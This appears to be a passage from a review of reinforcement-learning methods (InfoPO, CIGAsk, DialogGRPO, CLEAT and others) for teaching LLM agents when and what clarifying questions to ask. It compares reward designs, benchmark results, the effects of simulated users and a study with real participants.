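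Training also affected when agents asked questions. On ColBench and UserGym, a collection of eight interactive tasks, InfoPO's agents took more turns early in training and fewer later, and the information reward became concentrated in the first few turns of each interaction. UserRL's agents took fewer turns from the start of training and often acted without enough information. On τ²-Bench, where untrained agents rambled, InfoPO shortened conversations from the start of training.

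### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

InfoPO has no explicit reward for recognising that a request is ambiguous. Li and colleagues add one in their method, CIGAsk. To judge what the agent asked, CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply $u_t$ raises the probability of the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t, a_t, u_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t, a_t, \varnothing)$$

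A frozen copy of the model computes these probabilities, so the measure stays the same while the agent changes. The software limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. In the accounting example, when the agent asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request and the agent gave a wrong total. When it asked "Which period are you asking about?", the user gave the year and the agent answered correctly.

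This reward provides no signal when no rollout contains a question. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of the episode that depends on whether people labelled the request as ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew the intended meaning. The starting models had learned from examples of clarifying conversations but never asked a question themselves. The table shows what each reward contributed to the larger model on PACIFIC.

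| Rewards | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and question quality | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

This is the most direct evidence on how outcome reward alone affects clarification. Training with only that reward improved the answers by ten points, but the agent still guessed on more than nine in ten ambiguous requests. The bonus did the most to make the agent ask questions, and the reward for question quality improved the questions it asked. Without the bonus, about twice as many of the agent's attempts to ask a question failed, often because the agent wrote the user's reply itself.

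When the agent being trained, rather than the frozen copy, judged its own questions, the answer score fell to 60.7 and the agent asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat might show a smaller difference. In separate training on AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions of which 79 per cent are ambiguous, the full method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 11 to 51 per cent.

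### Asking too often

An agent can ask about most ambiguous requests and still ask many unnecessary questions. About 16 per cent of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, then in every hundred requests CIGAsk's agent asks a clarifying question on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so around 60 per cent of its questions are unnecessary.

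The bonus may encourage this. If an agent thinks a request is ambiguous with probability $p$, asking gives an expected bonus of $0.3(2p-1)$ and not asking gives $-0.3p$, so asking has the higher expected bonus whenever $p$ is above one third. If correctly staying silent also gave +0.3, the threshold would be one half. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the actual threshold may differ, but the bonus as written favours asking when in doubt. However, on two sets of ordinary trivia questions not used in training, the agent asked only 6 to 9 per cent of the time.

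Rewarding agents for gaining information can also lead them to ask fewer questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to ask questions on behalf of a separate customer-service agent. They rewarded each question by how much the reply raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal, and gave a reward of zero for saying nothing.

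| Who asks the questions | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained model | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Model trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Model trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |

The fall from 4.2 questions to 1.3 is large. The gain in completed tasks is uncertain, because the test had only 165 tasks and the gain was about two tasks in each of the test's two parts.

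Zhang and colleagues instead penalize each question in DialogGRPO, a method they used to train a 27-billion-parameter model. Before training, a stronger model proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answers them. A question's reward combines the facts it brings out immediately with the average final score of the conversations that can follow, minus a penalty for their length, so a question can be rewarded for making a later one possible. The trained model obtained missing information for more than 88 per cent of vague requests, and the researchers report that it did not ask too many questions when requests were complete.

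### Would the agent have managed without asking?

An agent can succeed in a conversation even if its questions didn't help. For example, if an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times, asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals something about the traveller but doesn't help the agent choose. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive does.

Huang and colleagues therefore define the value of asking about a missing fact $z$ as the difference it makes to the agent's own results:

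$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h)$$

$Q^\pi$ is the expected result if the agent asks about $z$ first, and $V^\pi$ is the expected result if it carries on as usual, including any questions it would ask anyway. Both depend on the agent's current policy $\pi$, so a question has no value if the agent ignores the reply, even if the reply is informative.

The CLEAT method estimates this value by replaying conversations. From the same point in a conversation, it usually runs two episodes in which the agent continues without asking, two in which it first asks about a promising fact, and one in which it first asks about a different fact. A small model called the controller learns to predict the difference in results between asking and not asking, while the agent learns from the results themselves. Each comparison is very noisy. If each run has a 50% chance of success, the difference in success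 rate between two pairs of runs has a standard error of 0.5, so the controller has to learn from many comparisons.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and included training with plain GRPO on task results alone. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs. IN3 contains both complete and underspecified instructions, and AskMind contains questions with a necessary fact removed.

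| Task | Untrained | GRPO | InfoPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 35.4 | 63.7 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 23.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 20.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| IN3, correct decision to ask or not | 65.7 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 84.0 |
| IN3, missing details recovered | 54.3 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| AskMind, correct answers | 38.7 | 39.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

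Outcome reward improved travel planning considerably but barely changed whether the agent decided to ask, which agrees with the PACIFIC result. InfoPO beat plain GRPO on six of the study's ten main measures and lost on four, often by small margins, so its advantage over outcome reward was less consistent here than in the InfoPO paper.

How an agent decides when to ask can matter more than how often it asks. CLEAT's agent asked about 85.6 per cent of the underspecified IN3 instructions. Huang and colleagues found that methods with similar rates on underspecified instructions could differ substantially in how often they correctly decided whether to ask across all instructions. For example, if half the instructions are complete, two agents might each ask about 86 per cent of the underspecified ones. If one also asks about 18 per cent of the complete ones and the other about 60 per cent, the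 first makes the right decision 84 per cent of the time and the second 63 per cent.

CLEAT has more help than the other methods, because another model lists the missing facts and a template turns the chosen one into a question. The agent therefore learns what to ask about but not how to phrase it. With the same help, GRPO's travel planning score rose only to 44.8 and its share of correct decisions on IN3 only to 70.0 per cent, so the help explains little of CLEAT's lead. The CLEAT agent still scored 59.5 on travel planning with the controller switched off after training.

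### When the user may stop answering

People can also end the conversation before the agent is ready. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for this situation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user and then wrote a full description. It was rewarded only at the end, in proportion to the share of hidden details its description recovered.

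In training, the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail. A "patient" user answered them all. An "impatient" user stopped at a point the assistant did not know in advance. If the budget is $B$ questions, the chance that this user answers question $i$ is

$$1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

When an agent doesn't know the limit on questions, it makes sense to ask the most valuable ones first. With a budget of four, the chances that the first, second, third and fourth questions get an answer are 100, 88, 65 and 35 per cent. Suppose the four questions would recover 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of what the user cares about. Asking them in that order recovers 83 per cent on average, while asking them in reverse recovers 61 per cent.

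Pranav M R and colleagues expected that training with impatient users might teach the assistant to ask about important details before trivial ones, but they found no sign of a benefit. When tested with impatient users, the assistant trained on such users recovered 65.9 per cent of the hidden details, while the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1 per cent. This may be partly because the reward counted every detail equally. The assistant had an incentive to start with the questions most likely to uncover something, but not to put important details first.

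Outcome reward taught the assistant what to ask. With patient users, recovery rose from 27.7 per cent before training to 78.2 per cent after training with such users. When the assistant could not ask questions, this training made no clear difference, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than from better guessing.

Outcome reward probably worked better here than on PACIFIC because the conditions were easier. The assistant had to ask its full budget of questions, so training could not teach it not to ask. The reward also gave partial credit, and training compared 32 rollouts per request.

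When the researchers let the assistants decide when to stop and doubled the maximum number of questions, both trained assistants asked fewer questions than before and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The loss was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of questions answered, so the problem seems to have been that the assistants stopped too soon. In training, they had never practiced deciding when to stop.

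### How much do simulated users distort the results?

Deng and colleagues found that if a simulated user reveals the goal in response to a generic question, the agent can earn the reward without learning to ask anything specific. Their training simulator therefore gave out facts only when the agent asked a specific, relevant question.

*InfoPO* checks for this problem. Of the 10 per cent of turns with the highest information reward, 59 per cent were targeted questions and 12 per cent were generic ones. Generic questions became much more common when the researchers removed the rule that reduces the information reward as outcomes diverge.

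The image assistant learned to ask broader questions, and 31 per cent of the simulated replies to the patient-trained version revealed two or more hidden details. Pranav M R and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, because only 1 per cent of the details the simulator revealed were on topics it had not been asked about. But the questions were 22 to 37 words longer than before training, so the number of questions understates how much the user had to read.

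A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. When *InfoPO* replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score on τ²-Bench rose from 17.3 to 21.5 per cent without further training, so some of its earlier failures were due to the simulated user's mistakes. Even when two simulators give similar results, that is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with people, because both simulators usually have the answer and cooperate.

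### Tests with real people

Most of these methods have been tested only on simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues ran the strongest test with people, a preregistered experiment with 76 participants. They mention that an earlier study of UserRL had only five participants. Each participant in the new experiment tried to recreate six photographs, three with the untrained assistant and three with the patient-trained one. For each photograph, the participant wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked, and the system then generated one image.

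| Average per photograph | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first request, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. The trained assistant's questions produced nearly twice the improvement, in less time and with fewer replies, although participants read and wrote more. The gains are small in absolute terms, perhaps because the first requests were already detailed (median 74 words).

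The participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, whereas the impatient simulator stopped at random, whatever the assistant asked. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough, but longer questions could also have put some of them off. An agent trained with this simulator can't learn about either reaction.

The experiment tested what the assistant asked but not whether it could judge when to ask, because the assistant asked a question on every turn and only the participant could end the conversation. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they always had the answer in front of them. The experiment therefore didn't cover people who are still deciding what they want, such as someone planning a holiday who may not know until they see the options.
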